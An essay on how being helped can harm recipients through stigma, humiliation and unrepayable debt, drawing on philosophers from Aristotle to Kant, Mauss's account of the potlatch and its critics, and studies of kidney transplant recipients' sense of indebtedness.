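# Stigma, humiliation and unreciprocated gifts: how being helped can harm

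## How help can harm the person helped

Help can leave a person materially better off and still harm them. Neighbours may look down on someone who accepts food, money, medical treatment or advice. The recipient may also think less of themselves, or feel bound to a helper they cannot repay. A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse. Writers on ethics have discussed such harms since antiquity, mostly as advice to givers. Anthropologists have since studied them through gift exchange, political philosophers through the design of the welfare state, and economists and psychologists through experiments on aid.

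### One parcel, three deliveries

A family could receive the same £40 parcel of groceries every week in three different ways. The law could grant it to every household with a child under five and have it posted in a plain box. A charity could hand it over at a table outside the town hall on market day, where shoppers can see who is in the queue. Or a prosperous neighbour could leave it at the back door. She is kind about it and tells nobody, but she will never need anything the family could offer in return.

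The three deliveries contain the same food, so a calculation that counted only calories and pounds would give them equal value, but few families would agree.

The market-day queue exposes the family to stigma, a mark that lowers a person in the eyes of others, in this case the mark of needing or receiving help. Because stigma depends on what other people think, it can harm a mother in the queue even if she does not know about it or does not care. For instance, a landlord who saw her there may turn her down for a flat.

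Shame is the painful belief that one lacks a quality one needs in order to have worth. A person can feel it without anyone else knowing. A father who thinks a decent man feeds his own children may feel ashamed when he opens a plain box of free food in his kitchen, even though the postman suspects nothing and the surgeon next door gets the same box. Humiliation is treatment by other people that gives a person good reason to think that others regard them as less than a full equal. A volunteer humiliates a mother by searching her shopping bag, before giving her a food parcel, to check that she hasn't spent her money on cigarettes.

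The search of the bag is also an expressive harm, one that lies in what an act conveys about a person, whatever its material effects. The mother loses ten seconds and gets her groceries, but the volunteer has treated her as a suspect because she is poor. Elizabeth Anderson's best-known objection to some theories of equality is that they would cause this kind of harm through state aid that expresses pity.

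The neighbour's parcel may involve no stigma or humiliation, but it still burdens the family with indebtedness, the felt or recognised obligation to make a return for help. This obligation rests on the norm of reciprocity, the rule that people should return a benefit with a benefit. Such debts are harmless between friends who swap tools and babysitting, and are often part of the pleasure. But the family's debt grows by £40 a week, and they have no prospect of clearing it. They may find themselves laughing at the neighbour's jokes, or keeping quiet when her dog digs up their beans.

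### Self-respect, esteem and humiliation

How serious the harm is depends on what it damages. It can damage self-respect, which is a person's sense of having the same basic worth and claims as anyone else. It can also damage standing, which is a person's position as an equal in the eyes of others and in the rules they live under. Rules can lower a person's standing even when their neighbours treat them decently. Until 1918, for example, British law denied the parliamentary vote to people on poor relief.

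Self-respect, as defined above, is recognition respect for oneself, though it is easy to confuse with pride in one's abilities. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall drew the standard distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Recognition respect means giving a fact its proper weight when deciding how to act. For persons, this means letting the fact that someone is a person limit what one may do to them, and everybody has an equal claim to it. Appraisal respect is a favourable judgement of how someone conducts themselves, as a person or in a pursuit such as carpentry or chess. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it and lose it. Esteem for ability alone doesn't require approval of someone's conduct, since one can admire the backhand of a tennis player who cheats.

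The distinction matters because nearly all help exposes a lack of something. A mathematician whose colleague finds the error in her proof has reason to think less of the proof, and perhaps of the care she took in checking it, but no reason to think that she counts for less than the colleague. Help can harm when the exposure, or the way the helper handles it, calls the recipient's basic worth into question. The recipient's own convictions can also cause the harm. The father with the plain box has made his worth as a person depend on what he earns, so he sees a shortage of money as a failing in himself as a person.

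In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent when its institutions do not humiliate people. He defines humiliation as any conduct or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Whether someone has been humiliated therefore depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel. A proud old man may feel humiliated when a nurse helps him out of the bath, though she is brisk and courteous and gives him no reason to. A farm labourer whose landowner tosses leftovers on the ground for him at Christmas may feel only gratitude, because he has never known anything else. On Margalit's account the landowner still humiliates him, so a survey that asked both men how they felt would misjudge both cases.

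Margalit distinguishes feeling humiliated from having a sound reason to feel humiliated. The drawback is that somebody must judge which reasons are sound, and an official who finds the claim form civil can use the distinction to dismiss claimants who find it degrading. But treating humiliation as only a feeling looks worse, because an institution could then cure it by wearing people down until they stopped minding. Margalit also has to answer the Stoic objection that a slave may be as worthy as his master, so nothing other people do can give anyone a sound reason to respect themselves less. His reply is roughly that self-respect depends on belonging among human beings, and other people can treat someone as though they did not belong.

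### Why benefits rankle

Much older writers noticed that people resent being helped, and they gave different explanations. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle traces the resentment to rank. His great-souled man ("the proud man" in W. D. Ross's translation) deserves great honour and knows it. He likes to give benefits but is ashamed to receive them, because giving marks a superior and receiving marks an inferior. He remembers the services he has done, forgets those he has received, and asks for little or nothing. If he does accept something, he gives back more, so that the original giver ends up in his debt. Marcel Mauss later described whole societies organised around gifts that demand a return.

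The great-souled man's shame at accepting a benefit is odd on Aristotle's own terms. Later in the same book, Aristotle defines shame as a kind of fear of dishonour and says that people feel it for voluntary bad actions. Accepting a benefit is not a bad action, so the great-souled man must dread the lower position itself. Aristotle is describing an aristocratic ideal, and he gives no advice here on how to help a poor man without making him feel small.

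In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes treats a gift as a sign of what the giver thinks of the recipient. Great gifts honour the recipient, because the giver is buying protection and acknowledging power. Little gifts dishonour him, because they are only alms and show that the giver thinks he needs small amounts of help. Philosophers began to call this kind of harm "expressive harm" three centuries later.

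In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that how a person feels about a benefactor depends on whether he sees the benefactor as an equal and whether he can hope to repay him. If he can hope to repay, he tends to love the benefactor, and the two may fall into a friendly rivalry over who can do more for the other. If the benefactor is an equal and the benefit is too great to repay, the recipient pretends to love him but feels "secret hatred". Like a hopeless debtor, he avoids his creditor and wishes him somewhere he would never have to see him again. Hobbes explains that "benefits oblige, and obligation is thraldom", so an obligation that can never be repaid is permanent bondage.

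The hatred disappears if the recipient acknowledges the giver as his superior. The debt then doesn't lower him any further, and his cheerful thanks honour the giver enough to be taken as repayment. This should trouble anyone who cares about equal standing. The family resent the neighbour's parcels because they think they are her equals. They could end the resentment by giving up that belief, but then, like Margalit's labourer, they would be grateful and worse off.

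Hobbes offers no cases, and his generalisation seems too strong, since people do accept large things they can't repay from friends without hating them. Ralph Waldo Emerson allows for this in his essay *Gifts*, published in the magazine *The Dial* in July 1843. He writes that "We do not quite forgive a giver," and he finds it degrading to depend on what others provide. But he thinks we can receive anything from love, because that is a way of receiving it from ourselves, while we cannot bear a gift from someone who sets himself up as a bestower.

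Emerson goes on to sympathize more with the ungrateful beneficiaries of Shakespeare's Timon than with Timon himself, a lavish Athenian who comes to hate mankind after the friends he enriched desert him. He argues that it is mean to expect gratitude and that the beneficiary is looking past the gift to the much greater store it came from. Most of *Gifts* concerns presents between people who already have enough. Emerson is more relaxed about necessities. If the man at the door has no shoes, he says, nobody need puzzle over what to give him, and it is best to let him judge his own need and to give all that he asks. Emerson describes the giver's satisfaction but does not discuss how the man without shoes feels.

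### Giving without humbling

One response to the harm that help can do is to give it better. Seneca's first-century treatise *On Benefits* says that hardly any error is more disgraceful than not knowing how to give or receive. Its second book opens with the rule that we should give as we would like to receive, which means willingly, quickly and without hesitation. Seneca says that a giver who clings to the gift as though he were being robbed earns no gratitude. He also tells a story about the philosopher Arcesilaus, whose friend was too ashamed to admit, even when he fell ill, that he could not pay for what he needed. Arcesilaus slipped a purse under the man's pillow so that he could find the money and would not have to receive it. Seneca also reduces the recipient's debt by counting glad acceptance as the first instalment of repayment.

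Immanuel Kant gave similar advice in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Baron and Fahmy collect the relevant passages in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant says that a rich man who shows that he wants to put someone under an obligation does not truly benefit that person, because this "always humbles the other in his own eyes". The rich man should act as though the other person, by accepting, had honoured him or put him under an obligation. Better still, he should give in complete secrecy. Kant also forbids forcing a gift on a sane adult according to the giver's own idea of happiness. Secret giving is in tension with this rule, since a man who finds a purse under his pillow has had no chance to refuse it.

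Kant suggests that a rich man who behaves as if he owed the money may not be entirely pretending. The rich can afford to be generous, he says, mostly because unjust government has favoured some people over others, and he doubts whether help from such wealth deserves to be called beneficence at all. Baron and Fahmy take him to be hinting that affluent people should regard much of what they give as a matter of justice. They also note that Kant does not recommend the same view to the recipients. He still considers gratitude a sacred duty that no act can completely discharge, and he asks the person who owes it to welcome the occasion and not to treat the kindness as a burden. A poor man may therefore end up giving endless thanks for something that was his by right.

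### Four questions to ask of any help

Between them these writers pick out four things that bear on whether a particular act of help will harm the person who gets it.

1. Who learns of the need?
2. What does the help imply about the recipient?
3. Can the recipient return the help, or refuse it?
4. Does the helper owe it?

On market day the whole town learns that the family is short of money, while only one person learns it from the back-door parcel. No one learns it from the postal parcel, but only because every household with a small child gets one. If the law kept it for poor families, some office would have to find out which families were poor, and those families would have to supply the evidence. Jonathan Wolff calls this experience "shameful revelation" when claimants find the facts shameful. Recipients can learn something too, since an unrequested offer of help can be their first sign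 that others think they are not coping.

What help implies about the recipient depends a good deal on how the helper chose whom to help. A parcel for all parents of small children implies that the recipient has a small child, while one reserved for poor families who can show that they manage their money sensibly implies that poor families generally do not. Some implications are unflattering and true but harmless. Providing a defendant in a Helsinki courtroom with an interpreter implies that the defendant speaks poor Finnish, which has no bearing on anyone's basic worth.

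Being able to return help is different from being able to refuse it. The family could turn the neighbour away, with some awkwardness, but they cannot repay her. Arcesilaus's friend might one day have repaid the money, if he guessed where it came from, but he never had the chance to decline it. The option to refuse is also of little use to people who can't do without the help, so a family with an empty cupboard is barely free to reject a parcel. Public provision makes help easier to return by spreading repayment over a lifetime, since the parents who get the box this year pay taxes before and after.

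Whether the helper owes the help affects the other answers. People don't feel humbled by their wages or think they must repay them, and a family with a clear claim to the groceries can accept them in a similar way. That is the strongest argument for giving aid as an entitlement. But a clerk can still sneer while handing over what the law requires, and the father with the plain box may believe that taking it is shameful even though he knows the law entitles him to it.

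## The potlatch: Mauss on gifts that must be returned

The family with the back-door parcels had no way to repay their neighbour, but only the two households knew it. On the Pacific coast of North America, a chief would put a rival in the same position in front of witnesses. He would hold a feast and give the rival more than he could easily return, and a rival who failed to return it lost his rank. English speakers call such a feast a potlatch, from a Chinook word for feeding or giving.

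The best-known account of the potlatch comes from the French sociologist Marcel Mauss (1872–1950), who never saw one and relied on reports by the anthropologist Franz Boas and others. In his 1925 essay, translated into English as *The Gift* (Mauss, 2002), he compares the potlatch with customs in Polynesia, Melanesia and the ancient world to understand why people feel bound to return gifts that are supposedly given freely.

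The hosts were the Tlingit, Haida, Tsimshian and Kwakiutl (now usually known as Kwakwaka'wakw) of Alaska and British Columbia, who lived well from fishing, hunting and furs. They scattered in summer to collect salmon and berries, then gathered in towns for the winter and spent much of what they had stored. A chief might hold a potlatch when a child married, a relative died or an heir took a title. He gave his guests food, oil and blankets. The most valuable gifts were coppers, decorated sheets of metal that each had their own name and value.

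Some chiefs went further and destroyed their property in front of the guests. They burned boxes of candlefish oil, thousands of blankets and even houses, and they broke coppers and threw them into the water. Mauss says they did this to show that they wanted nothing back and to make a sacrifice to the spirits. The rival then had to destroy as much or be "flattened".

A guest normally had to return more than he had received. Mauss puts the usual interest at 30 to 100 per cent a year. A man who got one blanket from his chief for a service would give back two when someone in the chief's family married. A chief who could not make a return lost face. Mauss means this almost literally, because a noble wore the mask of a spirit in the dances and had the right to embody it, and he could lose that right by failing at a potlatch. People said that one mythical chief who never gave a potlatch had a "rotten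 face".

The potlatch Mauss described may belong to a particular period. In a chapter of James and Allen's collection *Marcel Mauss* (1998), the French anthropologist Alain Testart cites later research by Helen Codere and Marie Mauzé. They found that the fiercely competitive potlatch probably developed only after 1850, when large amounts of valuable goods entered the region and a class of newly rich people appeared. The blanket-burning contests may therefore have come more from colonial trade than from any ancient rule of giving.

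### Giving, accepting and returning

Mauss finds three obligations in the potlatch. People must give, they must accept what others give them, and they must make a return.

A chief must give to keep his authority, because giving is the only way he can show that the spirits favour him. He must also invite everyone who has a claim to come. In a Tsimshian myth, a chief holds a feast to introduce his grandson, Little Otter, to his fellow chiefs. Little Otter can take the form of an animal, and the chief wants to make sure nobody kills him by mistake. But he forgets to invite one chief. Men from that chief's tribe meet Little Otter at sea with a seal in his mouth and kill him, and his mother dies of grief. Mauss compares the story to the European tale of the wicked fairy whom the parents forgot to invite to the christening.

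In the potlatch, refusing a gift is as bad as withholding one, because it suggests that a man is afraid he can't return it, and his name loses its "weight". Among the Kwakiutl, only a chief with acknowledged rank and past victories can refuse without a fight. At the "festival of fat", such a chief refuses the spoonful of fat that his host holds out and fetches one of his coppers to "put out the fire", which commits him to holding a festival of his own.

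People who can't yet make a proper return can sometimes delay it. In the Trobriand Islands, east of New Guinea, chiefs exchange necklaces and bracelets in a gentler ceremony called the kula. A man who has nothing good enough to give back may offer a lesser present in the meantime. The islanders say this present only "pierces" the skin, whereas a proper return bites. It appeases the giver but doesn't clear the debt.

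The duty to accept makes the duty to return much heavier. Unlike the family with the parcels, the potlatch guest can't avoid the debt by declining the gift, and his host may have chosen an amount meant to strain him.

### The hau

Mauss uses the Maori of New Zealand to explain why a gift binds its recipient. His main evidence is a statement by a Maori expert, Tamati Ranaipiri, to the ethnographer Elsdon Best. Suppose, says Ranaipiri, that you give me a valuable article and we set no price on it. I give it to a third person, who later gives me something in return. I must pass this second article on to you, whether it is desirable or not, because it is the *hau*, or spirit, of the one you gave me. If I kept it, I might come to serious harm or even die.

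On Mauss's reading, the article still contains something of the person who gave it, so the giver has a hold over whoever has it, much as an owner has a hold over a thief. The hau follows the article from hand to hand and seeks to return to its owner and its native soil, until the people who have used the article send back something of equal or greater value. Keeping a gift without making a return is dangerous because it means holding on to part of another person.

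The explanation has some obvious gaps. Ranaipiri's example needs three people, and Mauss admits that he finds the third person's role obscure. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *Stone Age Economics* (1972) that the hau here is more like the yield on a gift, so if I gain something by passing on your gift, the gain belongs to you. If he is right, the duty to return comes from a rule against profiting from someone else's generosity, and no spirit has to enforce it. Mauss also takes a Maori belief as a clue to customs among people who had never heard of the hau.

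But his idea that a gift carries something of the giver makes sense without the magic. The family may think of their neighbour whenever they open one of her tins, as some organ recipients think of the donor. They wouldn't feel this about tins from a supermarket, because the supermarket has no further interest in the family once they have paid.

### From the chief to the almsgiver

Mauss thinks the rule of return survives in modern Europe. People feel they must repay an invitation, and they try to outdo each other's rounds of drinks. He remembers a frugal family in a Lorraine village who ruined themselves entertaining guests at weddings, first communions and funerals. He then extends the rule to the poor. "The unreciprocated gift still makes the person who has accepted it inferior," he writes, and he recalls Emerson's "curious essay" on gifts. He says modern morality tends toward ending the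 patronage of rich almsgivers, who injure people without knowing it.

A chief at a potlatch competes with other nobles, and he loses if he can't answer a gift. Nobody expects a poor widow to return two sacks of coal for one, because nobody thinks she could compete. Mauss's remarks on hierarchy suggest why she might still feel lowered. He says that to give is to show that one is higher, a *magister* or master, and that to accept without giving back is to become a client and servant, a *minister*.

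The British anthropologist Mary Douglas takes this further in "No free gifts", her foreword to *The Gift*. She worked for some years at a charitable foundation, where newcomers quickly learnt that recipients do not like the giver, however cheerful he is. She argues that this is because the donor intends to be exempt from any return gift. Refusing a return puts him outside any mutual tie with the recipient, as if the recipient had nothing he could want. She concludes that there should not be any free gifts.

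Douglas's evidence is a memory of one office, and people who deal with foundations have other reasons to resent them, such as reporting forms. But her explanation goes against much of the older advice on giving. Arcesilaus hid a purse under his friend's pillow, and Kant thought complete secrecy better still. Douglas rejects Richard Titmuss's view that anonymous blood donation is the model of giving, because she doesn't believe a relationship can be anonymous. On her account, secrecy removes the debt by removing the relationship, which a sick man who needs rent money and not company may accept.

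Alms were not always free gifts in Douglas's sense. Mauss points out that the Arabic *sadaka* and the Hebrew *zedaqa* originally meant justice and only later came to mean alms. In what he calls the ancient morality of the gift, the rich have more than their share of luck, and the gods will take revenge on them unless they give some of it away. A beggar in such a society receives something the giver had to give to somebody.

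### Social insurance as a return

Mauss was an active socialist as well as a scholar. In the review essay *Marcel Mauss*, Hart (2007) writes that Mauss published scores of political articles in the years before *The Gift* and lost 10,000 francs on a cooperative bakery. Mauss hoped for an economic movement "from below" through unions, cooperatives and mutual insurance, and he condemned the Bolsheviks' violence.

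In *The Gift*, Mauss defends social insurance, under which workers, employers and the state share the cost of supporting people who can no longer earn.

1. A worker gives his life and labour, partly to his employers and partly to the community.
2. Whoever accepts a gift owes a return for it.
3. Wages do not fully discharge this debt.
4. The employers, and the state on behalf of the community, therefore still owe the worker something.
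5. What they owe him is some security against unemployment, sickness, old age and death.
6. A worker who draws on the insurance is therefore collecting a return and not accepting alms.

By the rules of the potlatch, a retired miner collecting his pension gave first, and his employers are the ones who would lose face if they gave nothing back. Mauss doesn't spell out this last step, but it is the one that matters to the miner. People whose writing was used to train AI systems could similarly say that they gave first when they accept help from those systems.

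Mauss's claim about wages is the weakest part of his argument. An employer can answer that he paid the agreed wage and owes nothing more. Mauss replies that a worker gives something of himself, "his time, his life", as well as the product of his hours. That is convincing for a miner with ruined lungs, since no weekly wage could have been a fair price for them, but less convincing for a well-paid clerk. And if wages can never settle the debt, it is hard to see why a pension would.

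The argument also doesn't help people who have never worked. A man of thirty who has been severely disabled since birth and will never hold a job has given no labour, so by these premises nobody owes him a return and his allowance is still alms. He may even be worse off than when all the poor lived on charity, because he is now alone in receiving it, while the miner is paid what he is owed. Mauss doesn't discuss such a man, and he insists that the individual must work and rely on himself rather than on others.

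Mauss could reply by counting more things as giving. A woman who has never earned a wage but has raised three children and nursed her father has given labour to the community. This reply covers many people who have "never worked", but it doesn't help the disabled man unless somebody strains to find a service he has performed, and he might find the search itself humiliating.

A better reply starts from Mauss's claim that the parties to these exchanges are clans, tribes and families, and that a chief gives and receives on behalf of his whole clan. The clan includes infants and invalids. If a modern society is a group of this kind, the disabled man belongs to it and shares in whatever its members have earned by giving over the generations. This argument would be harder to make for a refugee who arrived last month.

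Mauss can also appeal to the duty to give, which does not depend on an earlier gift. He says that people give partly because the recipient has a kind of property right over what belongs to the donor, and he wants the rich to think of themselves as the financial guardians of their fellow citizens. This duty covers everyone, including the refugee, but labour then plays no part in the argument. The disabled man can claim support because he lives among people who have plenty, and the miner could have made the same claim without mentioning his lungs.

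Douglas, who otherwise sides with Mauss, calls his attempt to support social democracy with the theory of the gift "very weak". She grants that social insurance expresses solidarity. But elected bodies legislate for it and fund it from taxes, and she says such payments cannot oblige people to one another in a contest of honour.

For the miner this looks like an advantage, because he has no benefactor to lose face in front of. But if the pension creates no obligation, it isn't a gift in Mauss's sense, and the potlatch offers little support for it. Social insurance would then spare people's feelings because it is so unlike a gift. Mauss may have partly seen this. He admires the welfare funds that industrialists were setting up, but objects that the employers alone run them. When workers help to pay for a fund and to run it, nobody in it can easily act as a benefactor to the others.

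### Duties that no one can enforce

Testart's main objection is that Mauss conflates two kinds of obligation. A shopkeeper who sells on credit has a legal right to payment and can use some form of constraint to get it, but a donor has no such right. In *What is a gift?*, Testart says that an exchange is marked by the requirement to give an appropriate counterpart in return. He argues that if every transfer carried the same duty of return, we could not tell giving from selling.

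Mauss does offer evidence that people enforced the return. He says that among the Kwakiutl, Haida and Tsimshian, a man who failed to reciprocate a potlatch could become a slave for debt. Testart, in James and Allen, traces this to a passage in which Boas explains that a man with poor credit who borrows 30 blankets may pawn his name for a year. He can't use the name until he has paid back 100 blankets, and the Kwakiutl call this "selling a slave". The man keeps his liberty, and his debt comes from borrowing blankets to hold a potlatch, not from failing to return one.

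Testart adds that no ethnologist has ever claimed that people enslaved a man for failing to return a potlatch. Edward Curtis, who described the Kwakiutl in 1915, called potlatches and loans at interest "entirely distinct". Mauss may also have confused the two when he gave interest rates, since Boas's figures for interest in that passage are for loans too.

Most of Mauss's theory can stand without his claim about slavery. Losing his name and rank is a heavy penalty for a chief, even if no court imposes it. Testart himself sees no reason why Kwakiutl chiefs would have returned potlatches less reliably than capitalists pay their debts, though he says nobody has the figures.

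For the person receiving help, a duty that no one can enforce may be worse than one that can be enforced. A borrower owes a definite sum, and once he has paid it the lender has no further claim. The family owe their neighbour nothing that a court would recognise, so no amount of money would settle the matter.

Testart's distinction also suggests a better defence of social insurance than Mauss's own. If the law entitles the miner to a pension, he can demand it, and he can appeal if an official turns him down. Nobody needs to decide whether his labour was a gift. The law can give the disabled man the same kind of claim.

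### Gifts that nobody may return

The British anthropologist Jonathan Parry raised another objection in *The Gift, the Indian Gift and the 'Indian Gift'* (1986), drawing on his fieldwork in Benares, India. Pilgrims and mourners there make religious gifts, called *dana*, to Brahmin priests. The priest must not give anything in return, because that would cancel the religious benefit to the giver. He also takes on the giver's sins with the gift. So the gift does carry something of the giver, as Mauss said, but the priest is not supposed to return it.

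Mauss noticed that *Gift* in the Germanic languages could mean both a present and a poison, and he thought a present was dangerous because it gave one person a hold over another. For the priests of Benares, the danger is the sin that comes with the gift, so an unreturned gift can harm the recipient without leaving them in debt.

James Laidlaw, also a British anthropologist, described an even freer gift in *A Free Gift Makes No Friends* (2000). Jain monks and nuns in north-western India live on food from lay households. They call unannounced, take a little from each house, and mix it together before eating. They don't accept food cooked especially for them, and they don't thank anyone. Each of these rules makes it harder for a household to think of a particular nun as someone it has fed, and for her to feel that she owes it anything.

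Mauss could answer that the householders are not disinterested, since they hope to gain religious merit. He quotes a passage of the Koran in which God repays a generous loan twofold. This may be right about the givers' motives, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the nun still owes the household nothing. Mauss also claimed little about India. In a footnote in Jane Guyer's translation, *The Gift* (Mauss, 2016), he says that he wants to show only the survival of "another law, another economy, and another mentality" beside the ordinary ones, which is compatible with free gifts. Douglas's view that there should be none is harder to defend, since the Jains designed one and it doesn't seem to humble the people who receive it.

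### Does the debt lower the recipient?

A sceptic might say that the debt does no harm of its own. The neighbour was richer than the family before she left the first parcel, and the parcel only reminded them of it. Some of the evidence fits this view. Mauss says that when a chief destroys property and his clan already recognise him as their superior, it seems that others do not always have to match him. A Jain nun accepts food all her life, and the people who feed her still revere her. Neither the clan nor the nun loses standing through the gift.

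Between rivals, the debt does seem to change a man's standing rather than only reveal it. According to Mauss, nobles win and lose rank in a "war of property" as they do in a real war, so a chief who can't answer a potlatch ends up lower than he began. Rank doesn't simply follow wealth, since at some potlatches a chief has to give away everything he has. The pawned name is a clearer case, although it involves a loan. A man who repays his 100 blankets is poorer afterwards, but he gets his name back. If the debt had only revealed how low he already stood, he could not have recovered his name by paying it.

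Debt therefore seems to lower people when their position relative to the giver is unsettled, as it is between Hobbes's equals, and to confirm their position when everyone already accepts it. Confirming it can also do harm, because the labourer who is grateful for leftovers on the ground has one more reason to think he belongs there.

Poor people in a modern democracy are in an awkward position between the two. They are legally their neighbours' equals, and usually believe it, but other people don't always treat them that way. The neighbour's money alone gave her no power over the family, who could have ignored it. After twelve months of parcels, they no longer feel able to complain about her dog.

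## Organ transplants: a gift that cannot be repaid

Someone who has received a kidney can't repay the debt the way a chief who owed blankets could, by giving back more blankets. They have no spare organ to return, nearly every country forbids them to pay for the kidney, and the donor may be dead.

Transplants also help to distinguish debt from the other harms that help can do. Hardly anyone thinks a woman is incompetent because her kidneys have failed, though a man who ruined his liver by drinking may meet some disapproval. The donor doesn't condescend to her, and a dead stranger never knew she existed. If she still feels burdened, it is probably because of what she received and what somebody else lost.

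### The tyranny of the gift

The American sociologist Renée Fox and her colleague Judith Swazey studied transplant centres at first hand for *The Courage to Fail* (1974) and *Spare Parts* (1992), the second written with Judith Watkins. They saw Mauss's obligations to give, accept and return among patients and their families. A patient's relatives feel that they must offer an organ. The patient feels that he must accept, because refusing would mean rejecting the relative who offered. But he can't repay the gift, because nothing he owns is worth as much as his life. Fox and Swazey called this "the tyranny of the gift". They compared it to the tie between a creditor and a debtor, and thought it could trap the donor, the recipient and both families.

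Donors can feel obliged to donate even before the operation. De Groot, Schipper and colleagues (2012), in *Decision making around living and deceased donor kidney transplantation*, held focus groups with donors and recipients from Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Of the 20 donors, five mentioned pressure from doctors, four from themselves and two from relatives. Some ties continued after the operation, and four donors spoke of meddling by other people or by the donor, who might talk about "my kidney".

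The families of dead donors can have similar trouble letting go. In the early years, doctors often told families and recipients about each other. Some families then tried to trace the recipient and take part in that person's life, which is partly why doctors came to prefer anonymity.

### A duty to look after the organ

Bourkas and Achille (2023), in *The psychosocial adjustment of kidney recipients across donation contexts*, interviewed 12 Canadians who had received a kidney between one and eight years earlier, seven from living donors and five from dead ones. All 12 felt they should look after the kidney so that the donor's sacrifice would not be wasted. Erich, whose donor had died, said he didn't own the kidney and was only its "steward". Nathaniel stayed away from public places during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because he wanted to get as much use out of the kidney as his sister had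 intended.

Erich believes that part of the donor stays in the gift, an idea Mauss would have recognised. Taking care of the organ is the closest Erich can come to giving something back, and it is hard to call this a harm because it also keeps him alive. Bourkas and Achille cite an earlier study in which kidney recipients who took all their medicines as prescribed felt more indebted than other recipients, but not more guilty.

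But transplanted organs sometimes fail whatever the patient does, and the recipient's duty to care for the organ can then turn into blame. *Perspectives on Peritoneal Dialysis and Kidney Transplant in Adolescents and Young Adults* (2026) quotes a young patient who did not want a kidney from someone they knew because "I could slip up one time and it rejects". Other recipients feel so indebted that they hide their distress. In *‘You have got a foreign body in there’* (2020), some kidney recipients felt guilty about being unhappy after such luck, and the fear of seeming ungrateful kept some of them from asking for help.

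Thanking the donor's family can be distressing too. Poole, Shildrick and colleagues (2011), in *The Obligation to Say ‘Thank you’*, interviewed 27 heart recipients, some on video. Of the 19 who had written to the donor's family, 15 reported or visibly showed significant distress. They were troubled by having to write anonymously and by how inadequate their thanks seemed. Five others were too upset to write, according to the review *Donor and Donation Images (DDI)* (2023). Caroline, one of the Canadian kidney recipients, put off her letter for almost five years because she was afraid of building a connection with the family and then losing the kidney.

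Some of this distress is probably sympathy, since a letter to bereaved strangers would be hard to write even if the writer owed them nothing. But recipients who complain that a "thank you" isn't enough are assuming that they should give something of equal value in return.

### Relatives and strangers

A patient who gets a kidney from a relative will keep seeing the person they are indebted to. Tobias, who received his father's kidney, felt so indebted that he kept his distance for several months and found it hard to look his father in the eye. Hobbes also describes debtors who avoid their creditors, but he attributes this to secret hatred, whereas Tobias had always been close to his father. His father noticed and told Tobias that he had donated the kidney as a gift to himself, because he wanted his son to live. Tobias felt better after that.

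Laura received a kidney from a close friend and told her that "there is no equality here". The friend said that she didn't want or need anything. They saved the friendship by talking about the imbalance and accepting it as permanent, which is a different solution from the one Tobias's father found.

The three Canadians who received a kidney from a brother or sister talked about gratitude and family pride, and none of them mentioned debt or guilt. Andrea said that her brother had done right by his family, which suggests that a gift is less of a burden when the recipient thinks relatives owe each other such things. But parents owe their children at least as much, and both people who received a parent's kidney felt guilty. Bourkas and Achille suggest that those two worried more because their parents were older and the operation put the parents' health and retirement at risk. Three recipients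 are too few to show that a sibling's kidney is easier to accept, and an earlier study found siblings acutely aware of the imbalance between donor and recipient.

Larger studies suggest that recipients feel somewhat more guilt when the donor is living. Griva and colleagues (2002) found more guilt among 76 people with a living donor's kidney than among 271 with a dead donor's. *Kidney-transplant patients receiving living- or dead-donor organs have similar psychological outcomes* (2020) found no difference between the two kinds of recipient in depression, anxiety or quality of life. People can apparently feel guilty towards a donor without being unhappier in general.

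Donating a kidney can also strengthen the relationship between donor and recipient. In Leiden, eight of the 15 recipients with living donors felt closer to the donor afterwards, while four felt an imbalance, including one who no longer dared to say no to the donor. None of the 20 donors mentioned an imbalance. Donors may not notice it, but these donors and recipients were not necessarily pairs. De Groot and colleagues also left out recipients whose new kidney had failed, who may have had worse relations with their donors.

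Recipients with dead donors have no such relationship to protect, but many of them think about the donor's family. Kathryn, another of the Canadians, exchanged letters with her donor's wife and learned that the couple's children had been teenagers when he died. She still prays for them. Her sorrow would remain even if she could repay the family, so it isn't simply a feeling of debt.

### Anonymity and letters

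Transplant services try to let recipients thank the donor's family without becoming indebted to people who can contact them directly. HonorBridge (2026), an American organ donation agency, advises recipients to leave out surnames and contact details until both sides want to stay in touch. Organ Donation New Zealand allows letters but won't arrange meetings, and it encourages recipients to wait at least three months before writing. In Australia, the Organ and Tissue Authority's *Writing to your donor's family* (2025) sets no time limit and says recipients don't have to write.

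Four of the five Canadians with dead donors were content with anonymity. Giuseppe thought that if he met the family he might feel indebted, and that they might expect him to. Kathryn, the fifth, felt a strong love for her donor and wanted a picture of him to keep in her purse, so that she would know who she was feeling it for. *Pure Altruistic Gift and the Ethics of Transplant Medicine* (2019) makes the related argument that anonymity can make the debt heavier, because the recipient cannot thank anyone properly.

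Both may be right about different people. In *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation* (2023), people who had given a kidney to a stranger generally valued anonymity because it protected both sides from an unequal relationship, and some wanted no gratitude. But in *Relinquishing Anonymity in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation*, anonymity had ended for 22 recipients of such kidneys, about one in nine, and all of them described the contact with their donor as positive. Most of these contacts happened because someone wanted them, so they don't show what would happen if services made meetings routine.

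Bourkas and Achille want services to arrange a meeting between a recipient and a donor's family only when each side has independently asked for one. Otherwise, a recipient who feels indebted may find it very hard to refuse a grieving mother, even when the service tells her she is free to. Helen, who received a kidney from a dead donor, preferred anonymity and was scared of learning too much about the donor, but she said she would meet the family if they asked.

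Letters may be a better return than recipients think. NHS Blood and Transplant quotes Ella, whose mother was a donor, as saying that a Christmas card from a recipient's daughter "meant the world to me". Organisations that want people to write will naturally choose such quotations, but Ella does not seem to have thought the card too small a return for her mother's organs.

### Repaying someone else

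A recipient who can't repay the donor might give to another person. Kidney chains work this way, although a member of the recipient's family usually donates instead.

1. A volunteer gives a kidney to a stranger.
2. The stranger's wife had offered him a kidney that didn't match, so she gives hers to a second patient.
3. The second patient's brother, who didn't match either, gives his to a third.
4. The chain goes on until someone has no willing relative or the next donor drops out.

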